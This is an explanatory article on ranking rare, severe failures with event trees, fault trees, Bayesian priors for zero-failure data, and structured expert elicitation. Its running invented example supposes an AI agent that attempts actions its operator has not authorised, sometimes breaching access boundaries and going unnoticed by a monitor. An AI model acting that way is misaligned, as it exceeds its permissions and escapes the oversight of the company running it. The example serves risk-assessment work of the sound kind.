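# Event trees for ranking unlikely but severe failures when precursor evidence is sparse

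## What an event tree calculates, and why rare failures are hard to rank

An event tree is a diagram that follows one triggering event forward through successive branch points to all its possible outcomes. Engineers use it to estimate how often to expect each outcome, including outcomes nobody has seen. The method dates from the 1960s. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for it, *Analysis techniques for dependability* (2010), lists users in aviation, nuclear power, chemical processing, offshore oil and gas, defence and transport.

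Event trees matter most for failures that are too rare to compare by counting. An operator with a hundred minor faults a year can rank them by counting entries in the logbook, but this doesn't work for a disaster that has happened once or never. Counting precursors, which are observed events that went part of the way along a path to the disaster, helps only a little if there are few of them. An event tree breaks that path into steps, some of which happen often enough to be observed. However, the tree's estimate depends on every step, and a few steps may have been observed almost as rarely as the disaster.

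### The parts of the tree and the multiplication rule

An event tree starts with an initiating event, which analysts usually express as a frequency per year. The tree then branches at each point where things can go better or worse. Many branch points represent a barrier, a safeguard that either works or fails. The IEC standard calls these barriers "mitigating factors" and notes that various industries call them lines of defence or protection systems. Other branch points represent circumstances, such as the weather or whether a gas cloud ignites. Each path ends in an outcome, called an end state, with its own frequency and severity.

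*Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to a large accident study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), contains an early event tree for a nuclear reactor. The initiating event is a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. Across the top, the analysts listed the five functions that should follow, in rough order of time: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air of the containment building, removing heat from the building, and keeping the building intact. Under each heading, every line splits in two, upward for success and downward for failure, so the five functions give 32 paths.

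Many of those paths make no physical sense. If emergency cooling fails at the outset, the core melts whether or not later cooling works, so that path needs no branch for later cooling. The analysts redrew the tree with separate headings for early and late cooling and, for simplicity, left out the shutdown heading. The new tree also had 32 paths, and removing the unnecessary branches left 12.

The frequency of an end state is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of every branch on the path:

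f(end state) = f(initiating event) × P(B₁ | I) × P(B₂ | I, B₁) × P(B₃ | I, B₁, B₂) × …

Here, I is the initiating event, B₁, B₂ and so on are the branches in order, and the vertical bar means "given". A branch probability is the chance of taking that branch given everything earlier on the path. If a tree begins with an electrical fire, for example, the failure probability for a smoke alarm should be the chance that it stays silent in an electrical fire, which may be well above its failure rate in routine tests.

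The UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis* adds a useful check, which is that the frequencies of all the end states must sum to the frequency of the initiating event. It also lists as a drawback that the method assumes all events are independent. That is hard to reconcile with its own instruction to make each branch conditional on the earlier answers, and the NRC appendix states outright that the form of the tree does not imply independence. Analysts introduce the assumption when they fill in the branches with figures from separate tests without asking whether one failure makes the next more likely.

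### An invented example

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software, and gives it limited permissions. This example and its numbers are fictitious. The initiating event is that the agent meets a task it cannot complete within its permissions, which happens 200 times a year. With probability 0.05, it then attempts an out-of-scope action, meaning one its operator has not authorised. A boundary, such as an access control, fails to block the attempt with probability 0.1. A monitor of the agent's activity misses the breach with probability 0.2. The damage from a missed breach is severe with probability 0.01. The boundary and the monitor are barriers. The first branch point concerns the agent's behaviour, and the last concerns how much harm it was in a position to do.

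| End state | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no attempt | 200 × 0.95 | 190 |
| The boundary blocks the attempt | 200 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 9 |
| The attempt breaches the boundary, the monitor catches it | 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The monitor misses the breach, damage is limited | 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.99 | 0.198 |
| The monitor misses the breach, damage is severe | 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.002 |

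The five frequencies sum to 200, as they should. The frequency of severe damage at a single company is 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years on average. Among 500 companies with identical agents and safeguards, severe damage would happen about once a year.

Such a tree fits real agents less well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that classical risk assessment presumes that analysts can identify the ways of failing in advance. Language models working in open-ended settings can fail in ways that hide the error, and the logic behind their decisions is opaque. The example avoids this problem by assuming that everyone at the company knows where the boundary is and what counts as crossing it.

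### Working backward with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Analysts place the failure, called the top event, at the head of the diagram and connect it to its causes through logic gates. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, while an AND gate means all of them must be present. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a fault tree has many starting events and one result, whereas an event tree has one starting event and many results.

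The top event of a fault tree can be the failure at a branch point of an event tree, and the fault tree then supplies the branch probability. Suppose the boundary in the example can fail in two ways. The first is that someone has set the agent's permissions too wide for the task, which has probability 0.04. The second is that a stray password lies within the agent's reach (0.25) and opens the system in question (0.25, given that there is one). The AND gate gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for the password route. If the two routes are independent, the probability that neither is open is 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.9, so the boundary fails with probability 0.1, the value used in the example.

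The company can obtain that number without having seen the boundary fail. It needs to know how often permissions are too wide and how often passwords are left lying around, and an ordinary audit can measure both. But the figures are still conditional on earlier events, so they should describe the occasions when the agent has already attempted something out of scope. If the agent tends to make the attempt when it has found a password, an audit of all tasks will give too low a figure.

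### The Reactor Safety Study

US nuclear regulators combined the two kinds of tree in the early 1970s because they had no core-melt accidents to count. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen proposed to calculate and add up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures, using fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data.

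The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. About 50 commercial plants were then running in the United States. Reactors of the relevant types had accumulated some 200 reactor-years of operation without any fuel melting, so the team had to estimate the risk rather than measure it. It adapted its event trees from the decision trees that business analysts used for choices with uncertain results, and changed the name because reactor safety systems are largely automatic and leave few decisions to make. The team used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths, then used fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system on a path would fail. Because the fault trees drew on data about pumps, pipes, valves, and operator and maintenance errors, the team could make these estimates even where no record existed of the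 whole system failing. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale application of event trees and fault trees.

The team estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. It could not have obtained that figure by counting melts in the operating record. At that rate, 200 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.01 melts, and at ten times that rate, 0.1. The record would probably show no melts in either case, so counting them could hardly distinguish the two rates.

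The event trees made it possible to estimate the probabilities of accidents that had not been observed, but the estimates remained uncertain. The study gave a rough uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities in its curves comparing reactor accidents with other disasters. In *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, the NRC concedes that the study team presented its very low probabilities with more assurance than the limited data allowed. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1978 an outside review praised the method but criticised the study.

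### Risk as three questions

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), in which a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A triplet (s, p, x) describes the scenario, likelihood and damage for each possibility, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. An event tree is one way to produce this set. Each path is a scenario, the multiplication rule gives its likelihood, and the end state determines the damage.

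Calculating the damage often takes separate work. The reactor team, for instance, had to combine its estimates of radioactive releases with weather records and census data to estimate deaths.

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. They prefer "probability and consequence", since the product equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. In the AI agent example, suppose a breach that the monitor catches costs 5 units of money and severe damage costs 2,000. Caught breaches then cost an average of 0.8 × 5 = 4 units a year, and severe damage costs an average of 0.002 × 2,000 = 4 units a year. The averages are equal, but the company can budget for caught breaches and might not survive severe damage.

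### Where the observations run out

Suppose the company watches its agent for ten years and nothing about the agent or its safeguards changes in that time. This is a generous assumption, since a company may replace the underlying model every few months. The company will see 2,000 tasks that the agent cannot complete within its permissions. On average, these will include 100 attempts, 10 breaches and 2 breaches that the monitor misses. The estimate of how often the agent makes an attempt therefore rests on 2,000 cases, the estimate for the boundary on 100, and the estimate for the monitor on 10. The estimate of how often a missed breach does severe damage rests on only two cases.

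Other figures would show the same pattern, because every barrier that works removes cases from the branches behind it. A well-defended system therefore produces the least evidence about its last steps. Yet the event tree multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, so an error in the last one changes the answer as much as a proportional error in any other. If the chance that a missed breach causes severe damage is really 0.1 instead of 0.01, severe damage comes once in 50 years instead of once in 500. Two missed breaches that did only limited damage would do little to distinguish these possibilities, because the chance of that outcome is 98 per cent if the true figure is 0.01 and 81 per cent if it is 0.1.

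Part of the uncertainty is chance variation, which remains even when every branch probability is known exactly. Breaches in the example average one a year, but about 37 per cent of years will have none and about a quarter will have two or more. The rest of the uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the branch probabilities, and evidence can reduce it.

Kaplan and Garrick separate the two by using "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence. In one of their examples, a man in Los Angeles had a rattlesnake in his mailbox without knowing it. He would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said the opposite. Their probabilities differed because they had different information about the same mailbox.

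When analysts are unsure how frequent an event is, they draw a probability curve over its possible frequencies. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a missed breach does severe damage 1 time in 1,000 or 19 times in 1,000. The average is 0.01, so the analyst gives the next missed breach the same probability of severe damage as if 0.01 were known to be correct. But if a breach is missed once every five years on average, severe damage occurs either once in 5,000 years or about once in 260. The analyst doesn't know which, and a single figure of 0.002 a year leaves out that uncertainty.

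Kaplan and Garrick reject the claim that probability is useless without enough data, arguing that there is nothing else to use in that situation. This seems right. They also hold that two rational people with the same total background of information must draw the same curve. That is easier to believe for the boundary, which has 100 trials, than for the final branch, where two missed breaches in ten years barely change the curve the analyst drew before seeing the data.

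## Estimating a branch from few or no observed failures

Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise the probability curve for a branch when observations arrive. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before using the data. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by the chance that this value would have produced the data, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The new distribution is called the posterior.

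### Failures in trials and events in time

Suppose a branch has an unknown failure probability p, the same in every trial, and the record shows x failures in n independent trials. The chance of that record is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x). Analysts usually take the prior from the beta family, whose curves are proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), because the multiplication then gives another beta curve:

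prior beta(a, b) → posterior beta(a + x, b + n − x), with mean (a + x) / (a + b + n)

A beta(a, b) prior therefore has the same effect as adding a + b imaginary trials, of which a are failures. With plenty of real trials, the imaginary ones hardly matter. In the AI agent example, the boundary fails in 10 of 100 attempts over ten years. A uniform prior, beta(1, 1), which treats all values of p as equally likely, gives a posterior mean of 11/102, or 0.108. The other common default, the Jeffreys prior, is beta(0.5, 0.5) and gives 10.5/101, or 0.104.

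Someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about the odds p/(1 − p), but a prior that is uniform in p is not uniform in the odds. Jeffreys's rule avoids this problem because it leads to the same prior whichever scale the analyst starts from. For a probability, the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does.

An initiating event has no natural number of trials, only a count over some period. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the matching family of priors is the gamma:

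prior gamma(a, b) → posterior gamma(a + x, b + T), with mean (a + x) / (b + T)

Here *x* is the number of events in *T* years, and the prior acts like *a* events in *b* imaginary years. The 2,000 initiating events in the agent's ten-year record put the rate near 200 a year under any reasonable prior. The prior matters far more for the early US reactors, which had no core melts in 200 reactor-years. The Jeffreys prior for a rate has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, so the posterior mean is 0.5/200, or one melt per 400 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated one per 20,000.

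### When no failure has occurred

*Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) opens with a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a supporter of a gas pipeline called the safety of a series of its joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site. This claim amounts to dividing zero failures by the number of trials and taking the result, zero, as the true probability of failure.

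The same mistake is easy to make on the last branch of the AI agent example. Suppose none of ten recorded missed breaches did severe damage. At the example's rates, one company would need 50 years to collect ten missed breaches, and five identical companies would need ten years. The Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean of 0.5/11, or 0.045, and the uniform prior gives 1/12, or 0.083. Missed breaches occur 0.2 times a year, so severe damage would occur once in 110 years by the first estimate and once in 60 years by the second. The example's original figure of 0.01 gave once in 500 years.

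Both estimates use the same ten cases, yet one is nearly twice the other. When x is zero, the posterior mean is a / (a + b + n), so its numerator comes entirely from the prior. The ten cases rule out high probabilities. If half of all missed breaches did severe damage, the chance of seeing none in ten would be about 1 in 1,000. But the cases barely distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001, because the chance of seeing none in ten is 90 per cent at 0.01 and 99 per cent at 0.001.

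*Reference Analysis* warns that flat priors, which people presume to be noninformative, often hide unwarranted assumptions that can dominate the result. An analyst who picks the uniform prior here to express no opinion is in fact assuming a 99 per cent probability that p is above 0.01, which weighs heavily against the original figure. After ten missed breaches without severe damage, that probability is still about 90 per cent.

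The analyst can calculate an upper bound on p without a prior by finding the largest p that gives ten trials with no failure at least a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p = 0.26, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. At that value, severe damage would occur about once in 19 years.

For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n, known as the "rule of three", because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster with some procedure. They state it for n above 30. At n = 10 it gives 0.30, while the exact bound is 0.26.

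The posterior mean falls to 0.01 or less after 49 missed breaches without severe damage under the Jeffreys prior, or 98 under the uniform prior. The upper bound falls that far only after 299, which would take a single company about 1,500 years to accumulate.

Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object to using the rule of three when there are no failures and the plain fraction x/n when there are some, because choosing the method after seeing the data violates basic statistical principles. If one barrier has no failures in 100 trials and another has one, the first gets 3/100 and the second gets 1/100, so the barrier with the better record looks three times worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same complaint about comparisons between medical interventions. For a ranking, putting two barriers in the wrong order matters more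 than slightly overestimating either one.

### Starting from a known average

In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) describe default priors and upper bounds as pessimistic estimates and give two alternatives that use outside information. If the analyst has records from similar equipment, a model can combine them. If only a summary of those records is available, the analyst can use a constrained noninformative prior, which keeps the published mean and otherwise stays as close as possible to the Jeffreys prior. For a branch probability, this prior is approximately a beta distribution with a = 0.5 and b chosen to give that mean.

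Suppose a trade body publishes an average probability of 0.01 that a missed breach does severe damage. The prior is then roughly beta(0.5, 49.5), which is equivalent to adding 50 imaginary trials to the data.

| Prior | Mean before data | Mean after 0 severe in 10 | Mean after 2 severe in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.23 |
| Constrained, average 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

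The constrained prior looks sensible in the middle column, where it avoids an absurd starting point of 0.5. The last column is more worrying, because the estimate is still only 0.04 even though a fifth of the recorded breaches did severe damage.

*Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010) examines this problem in probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) for reactors. Its example is a motor-driven pump with an average failure probability of 0.001, which operators try to start 50 times. If the pump fails 25 times, the constrained prior gives a posterior mean of only 0.05, a tenth of what the Jeffreys prior gives. This happens because the constrained prior assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,000 to values above about 0.01, and no plausible number of failures in 50 trials can overcome that thin upper tail.

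Kelly and his co-authors compare three priors that make more allowance for unexpected data. The first is a mixture that gives the pump a 99 per cent chance of being in a good state and a 1 per cent chance of being in a degraded state with ten times the average failure probability. After 10 failures in 50 starts, the mixture gives a mean of 0.0575, compared with 0.019 under the constrained prior, but the degraded state limits how far the estimate can rise. The second prior, the logistic-normal, places a bell curve on the logarithm of the odds and has a somewhat heavier tail. The third replaces the bell curve with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still. This prior keeps the estimate low after 0 or 1 failures in 50 starts, but from 2 failures upward the data determine the estimate.

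That behaviour suits a last branch well, since a published average for AI agents could easily come from agents unlike the ones being assessed. But it helps only once a failure has been recorded. Until then, the borrowed average largely determines the estimate. The same is true of rates. A constrained prior centred on one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years carries as much weight as 10,000 reactor-years of data, so adding 200 observed reactor-years without a melt lowers the mean only to one per 20,400.

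### Borrowing records from similar systems

An analyst who has the individual records, rather than only an average, can build a hierarchical model. Each system has its own p, and the model treats these values as draws from a common population, for example a beta distribution whose a and b are also unknown. The analyst puts a prior on a and b and estimates them together with each system's p. Analysts of nuclear plant data usually call this a two-stage Bayesian model. *Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2003) reviews its assumptions and checks the software that applies it to ZEDB, a nuclear reliability database.

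Suppose ten companies have each had ten missed breaches. Nine had no severe damage, and the tenth had two cases. Simple averaging gives every company a severe-damage probability of 2/100, or 0.02. El-Gheriani (2017), in *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties*, a thesis on offshore oil and gas accidents, warns that averaging across sources like this gives misleading results. The companies' probabilities may differ, and the amount of variation affects each company's estimate. If the companies are much alike, their probabilities might follow a beta(1, 49) distribution, which gives estimates of 0.017 for each of the nine and 0.05 for the tenth. If they vary widely, the distribution might be beta(0.1, 4.9), which has the same mean of 0.02 but gives estimates of 0.007 for each of the nine and 0.14 for the tenth.

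A hierarchical model estimates from the data how alike the companies are. Two severe cases are weak evidence about this, so the prior for a and b still matters a good deal. The method works better with more sources and events. El-Gheriani applied it to ships striking icebergs, platforms running aground under tow, and platform fires. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, added counts of near accidents to a hierarchical model of offshore blowouts and reported that it outperformed conventional approaches.

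All this borrowing assumes that the systems are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the records the analyst has no reason to expect one system to do worse than another. Apostolakis, a nuclear risk analyst, rejects that assumption for worldwide counts of reactor accidents. He says they wrongly treat Three Mile Island Unit 2, whose core partly melted in 1979, as exchangeable with today's reactors. He adds that even sister units on one site can have different main sources of risk. In his view, regulators can draw useful qualitative lessons from operating experience but should not base decisions on accident frequencies calculated from it.

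Borrowing records from other companies can also make a risk look too low. Suppose the nine companies let their agents only read files, while the tenth lets its agent make payments. The nine clean records then provide almost no evidence about the harm a missed breach could do at the tenth company. An analyst who knows about the payments should not pool the last branch, although pooling the monitor's record might still be reasonable if all ten use the same monitor. Old records raise the same difficulty as records from other companies. Kelly and colleagues note that when a system is changing, heavy reliance on past data produces priors that outweigh the new data.

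### Carrying the uncertainty through the tree

Once every branch has a posterior, analysts use Monte Carlo sampling to estimate the uncertainty in each end state's frequency, because the distribution can rarely be derived by hand. They draw one value for the initiating frequency and one for each branch probability along the path, multiply them, and record the product. After thousands of repetitions, the recorded products approximate the probability distribution of the end state's frequency.

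De Persis, Bosque and colleagues (2019) do this for fault trees in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks*, and apply it to the re-entry of a European Space Agency cargo craft. In a small demonstration, they give the probabilities of four basic events, p₁ to p₄, the same beta(4, 10) prior. The top event occurs if event 1 occurs, or event 2 occurs, or events 3 and 4 both occur, so its probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃p₄). They draw 10,000 sets of the four probabilities and calculate the top event's probability for each set.

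In the AI agent example, the last branch contributes far more uncertainty than the others. If the other branches keep their stated values and the last one has its Jeffreys posterior after ten missed breaches, the 5th percentile for severe damage is once in about 26,000 years, the median is once in about 230, and the 95th percentile is once in 29. Engineers often summarise such a spread by its error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile of an uncertain frequency to its median, which here is about 8. Kelly and colleagues describe an error factor of 10 as quite diffuse for a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, since it implies a factor of 100 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The distribution for severe damage spans a factor of almost 900 because it extends by a much larger factor below the median than above it, and the error factor measures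 only the spread above.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the shortcut of multiplying the branches' 95 per cent bounds compounds their pessimism, so the result has less than a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded. For two independent lognormal quantities with equal spread, the product of the 95th percentiles is the 99th percentile of the product. For four such quantities, only 1 draw in 2,000 would exceed the product of the 95th percentiles. A path with many branches would therefore look worse than a path with few merely because the analyst had applied more safety margins to it.

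Sampling has its own trap when two branches draw on the same data. Suppose the company runs two copies of a new monitor, and a breach does harm only if both miss it. Suppose also that, for any given p, the two copies miss breaches independently. The company has tested the monitor ten times without a miss, so its Jeffreys posterior for p has a mean of 0.045. An analyst who samples the two branches separately gets an average of 0.045², or 0.0021, for a double miss. But there is only one unknown p, and each draw should use it for both branches. The correct average is the mean of p², which follows from the definition of variance:

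mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p

For this posterior, the probability that both copies fail is 0.0057, which is 2.75 times the figure from sampling p separately for each copy. With three copies, the ratio is more than 11. The extra probability comes from the chance that the monitor is poor, in which case every copy is poor. If the company knew p exactly, its variance would be zero and the two methods would agree.

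The same uncertainty lowers the chance of at least one failure over repeated trials. If the probability p that severe damage follows a missed breach is known to be 0.045, the chance of at least one severe case in the next ten missed breaches is 37 per cent. If p instead has the Jeffreys posterior with that mean, the chance is 29 per cent, because failures tend to cluster where p is high. Adding a margin in one direction can't correct for shared uncertainty, so an analyst has to sample it properly.

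De Persis and colleagues sample their basic events independently, which is debatable given how they set the priors. An expert states a range for one "cornerstone" event, and comparisons with that event scale the range up or down for all the others. If the first range is too low, the rest will tend to be too low. Independent sampling leaves out this shared error and is likely to make the final curve too narrow.

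### Whether one curve can represent ignorance

The differences between the default priors raise a more basic doubt about using any single probability curve when almost nothing is known. Cook and Unwin (1986), in *Controlling Principles for Prior Probability Assignments in Nuclear Risk Assessment*, acknowledge that critics could fault conventional nuclear risk assessment for "inscrutable and unjustifiably 'precise'" judgements. In response, they propose keeping probability curves but using fixed principles to derive them from the modest inputs a simple bounding analysis would need.

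Such principles still leave choices open. The constrained noninformative prior, for instance, maximises entropy, a measure of a distribution's uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues observe that entropy has no single clear definition for a continuous quantity, so different definitions give different "maximally uncertain" distributions.

Supporters of interval probabilities conclude that the analyst should use a set of priors instead of choosing one, and report the lowest and highest results. For the last branch, the set might contain every beta prior worth one imaginary trial, with the parameter a anywhere between 0 and 1. After ten missed breaches and no severe damage, the posterior mean lies between 0 and 1/11, or 0.09. The estimated frequency of severe damage is then between zero and once in 55 years. The interval narrows as trials accumulate, so its width shows how much evidence there is,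 whereas a single mean of 0.045 could come from ten trials or ten thousand.

Defenders of the single curve reply that its spread already conveys this. The Jeffreys posterior runs from 0.0002 at the 5th percentile to 0.17 at the 95th, which is too wide to be mistaken for precise knowledge. They can also object that the interval's endpoints are arbitrary. If the priors carry the weight of two imaginary trials instead of one, the upper end rises from 0.09 to 0.17. If the set contains every possible prior, the interval runs from 0 to 1 and no amount of data will narrow it. An interval may also fail to settle a decision. If a company must choose between spending its budget on a failure with a frequency between 0 and 0.018 a year and one with a frequency between 0.001 and 0.005, the intervals show only that either could be more frequent.

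Supporters of intervals consider that last result correct because the record does not show which of the two failures ranks higher. That is a persuasive account of the evidence, but the company must still decide where to spend its budget. As a workable compromise, it can rank the failures under several defensible priors. If the order stays the same, the choice of prior hardly matters. For the last branch, the three priors in the table give estimates from 0.008 to 0.083 after ten missed breaches, a tenfold range that could easily change the order. If it does, the company needs better information about that branch and may have to ask people who know what the agent could reach and what harm it could do there.

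## Obtaining branch probabilities from experts

Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. In the AI agent example, the company might ask three engineers how likely a missed breach is to do severe damage. One may picture a leaked customer list, another may picture a stolen payment, and the third may include breaches the monitor would catch. Their answers could differ even if they agreed about every fact.

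### Asking about one branch

The analyst first defines the outcome so that someone can check it later. Severe damage might mean a loss of at least 1,000 units of money within 90 days of the breach. The analyst then states what has already happened at that point in the tree: the agent attempted an out-of-scope action, the boundary failed to block it, and the monitor missed it. These conditions matter because the breaches a monitor misses may be the slow ones that do harm for weeks. The analyst should also specify in the question which systems the agent can reach.

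Many people find small probabilities easier to think about as counts, so the analyst asks how many of 1,000 such breaches would do severe damage. Each engineer gives a median, a low figure that the true count has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that experts often put the low figure for a very small percentage at zero, which would imply a 5 per cent chance of a negative value. If an engineer thinks the rate could be 1 in 10,000, the analyst can ask about 100,000 breaches instead. Hanea and Nane also recommend testing the questions on one or two specialists who will not serve on the panel.

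Suppose engineer A answers 1, 10 and 100. The median, 10, corresponds to a probability of 0.01, but the expected frequency of severe damage depends on the mean. If a lognormal curve fits A's answers, the mean is about 0.027, because the curve extends much further above the median than below it. An analyst who used the median in the tree would understate A's estimate of the frequency by a factor of 2.7.

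### Cooke's classical model

Engineer B answers 1, 5 and 25, and engineer C answers 1, 2 and 4. Lognormal curves fitted to these answers have means of 0.008 and 0.002, so the highest of the three engineers' estimates is about 12 times the lowest. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, combines such answers by testing the experts and giving more weight to those who score well.

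The test consists of calibration questions, also called seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know. The best ones concern the same subject as the real questions and have answers due for publication shortly after the elicitation. If no such data exist, analysts ask about a related subject. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, where the calibration questions concerned the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. The company could take questions from an unpublished audit, such as how many of 500 stray passwords opened a payment system. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, while Hanea and Nane advise at least 15.

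An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the percentiles are right, 5 per cent of true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45 per cent in each of the middle two, and 5 per cent in the highest. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares observed over M questions s₁ to s₄. The model measures the mismatch between them and converts it to a score:

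mismatch = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2M × mismatch)

Here, χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard tool for comparing observed counts with expected ones. The score is roughly the chance that an expert whose percentiles were right would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a bad one.

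An expert could calibrate well with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, then extends it by 10 per cent at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that range in the expert's four bins, then:

information score = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

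An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. When answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, as they easily can for rare failures, analysts measure the range on a logarithmic scale.

The expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the average information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the calibration questions. Suppose the three engineers answer ten of them, with these results before any cut-off:

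| Engineer | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

C has by far the highest information score but almost no weight, because six of the ten true answers fell outside C's ranges. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of hundreds or more, while information scores differ only by small factors, so calibration mostly determines the weights. The weighted average of the three means is 0.023, which implies severe damage about once in 215 years. With equal weights, the estimate would be about once in 400 years.

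Ten questions can establish little about an expert's reliability, as B's score shows. Four true answers fell outside B's 90 per cent ranges, which would happen to a reliable expert only about 1 time in 80. Yet B's score of 0.10 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hanea and Nane note that the chi-squared approximation is poor with ten questions, and they advise against reading much into differences between good scores.

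The classical model averages the experts' probability curves rather than their percentiles. If one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles would give a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report a case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged curves was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging curves with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from averaging them with performance weights. Adding experts may not make a simple average reliable. Cooke (2026),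 in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that single-number forecasts have so many extreme errors that the average error may never converge.

### Whether performance weights improve forecasts

About three-quarters of the 530 experts whom Cooke and his co-authors reviewed had calibration scores below 0.05. This is a strong reason to test experts, but it does not prove that weighting them by their scores improves the estimates analysts need. Analysts turn to experts when data are missing, so researchers can rarely check those estimates directly. Instead, researchers calculate weights from some of the calibration questions and test the combined forecast on the rest.

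Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights for 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. They set the performance weights using 80 per cent of each panel's questions, tested them on the other 20 per cent, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 panels, which would happen by luck about 1 time in 1,000. The typical gain in the product of calibration and information was 44 per cent. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 panels, and performance weights did better in 42 of them, with a typical gain of 63 per cent.

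The gain from performance weighting comes from narrower ranges. On the test questions, performance-weighted forecasts had a lower average calibration score than equally weighted ones (0.43 compared with 0.54), but they were considerably more informative. That tradeoff is good for many purposes, but on the last branch of a tree for severe failures, a company may prefer a wider range that includes the true value more often.

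Earlier tests had been less favourable. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, left out one question at a time, calculated the weights from the others and tried to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 panels and found a significant advantage, but found no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

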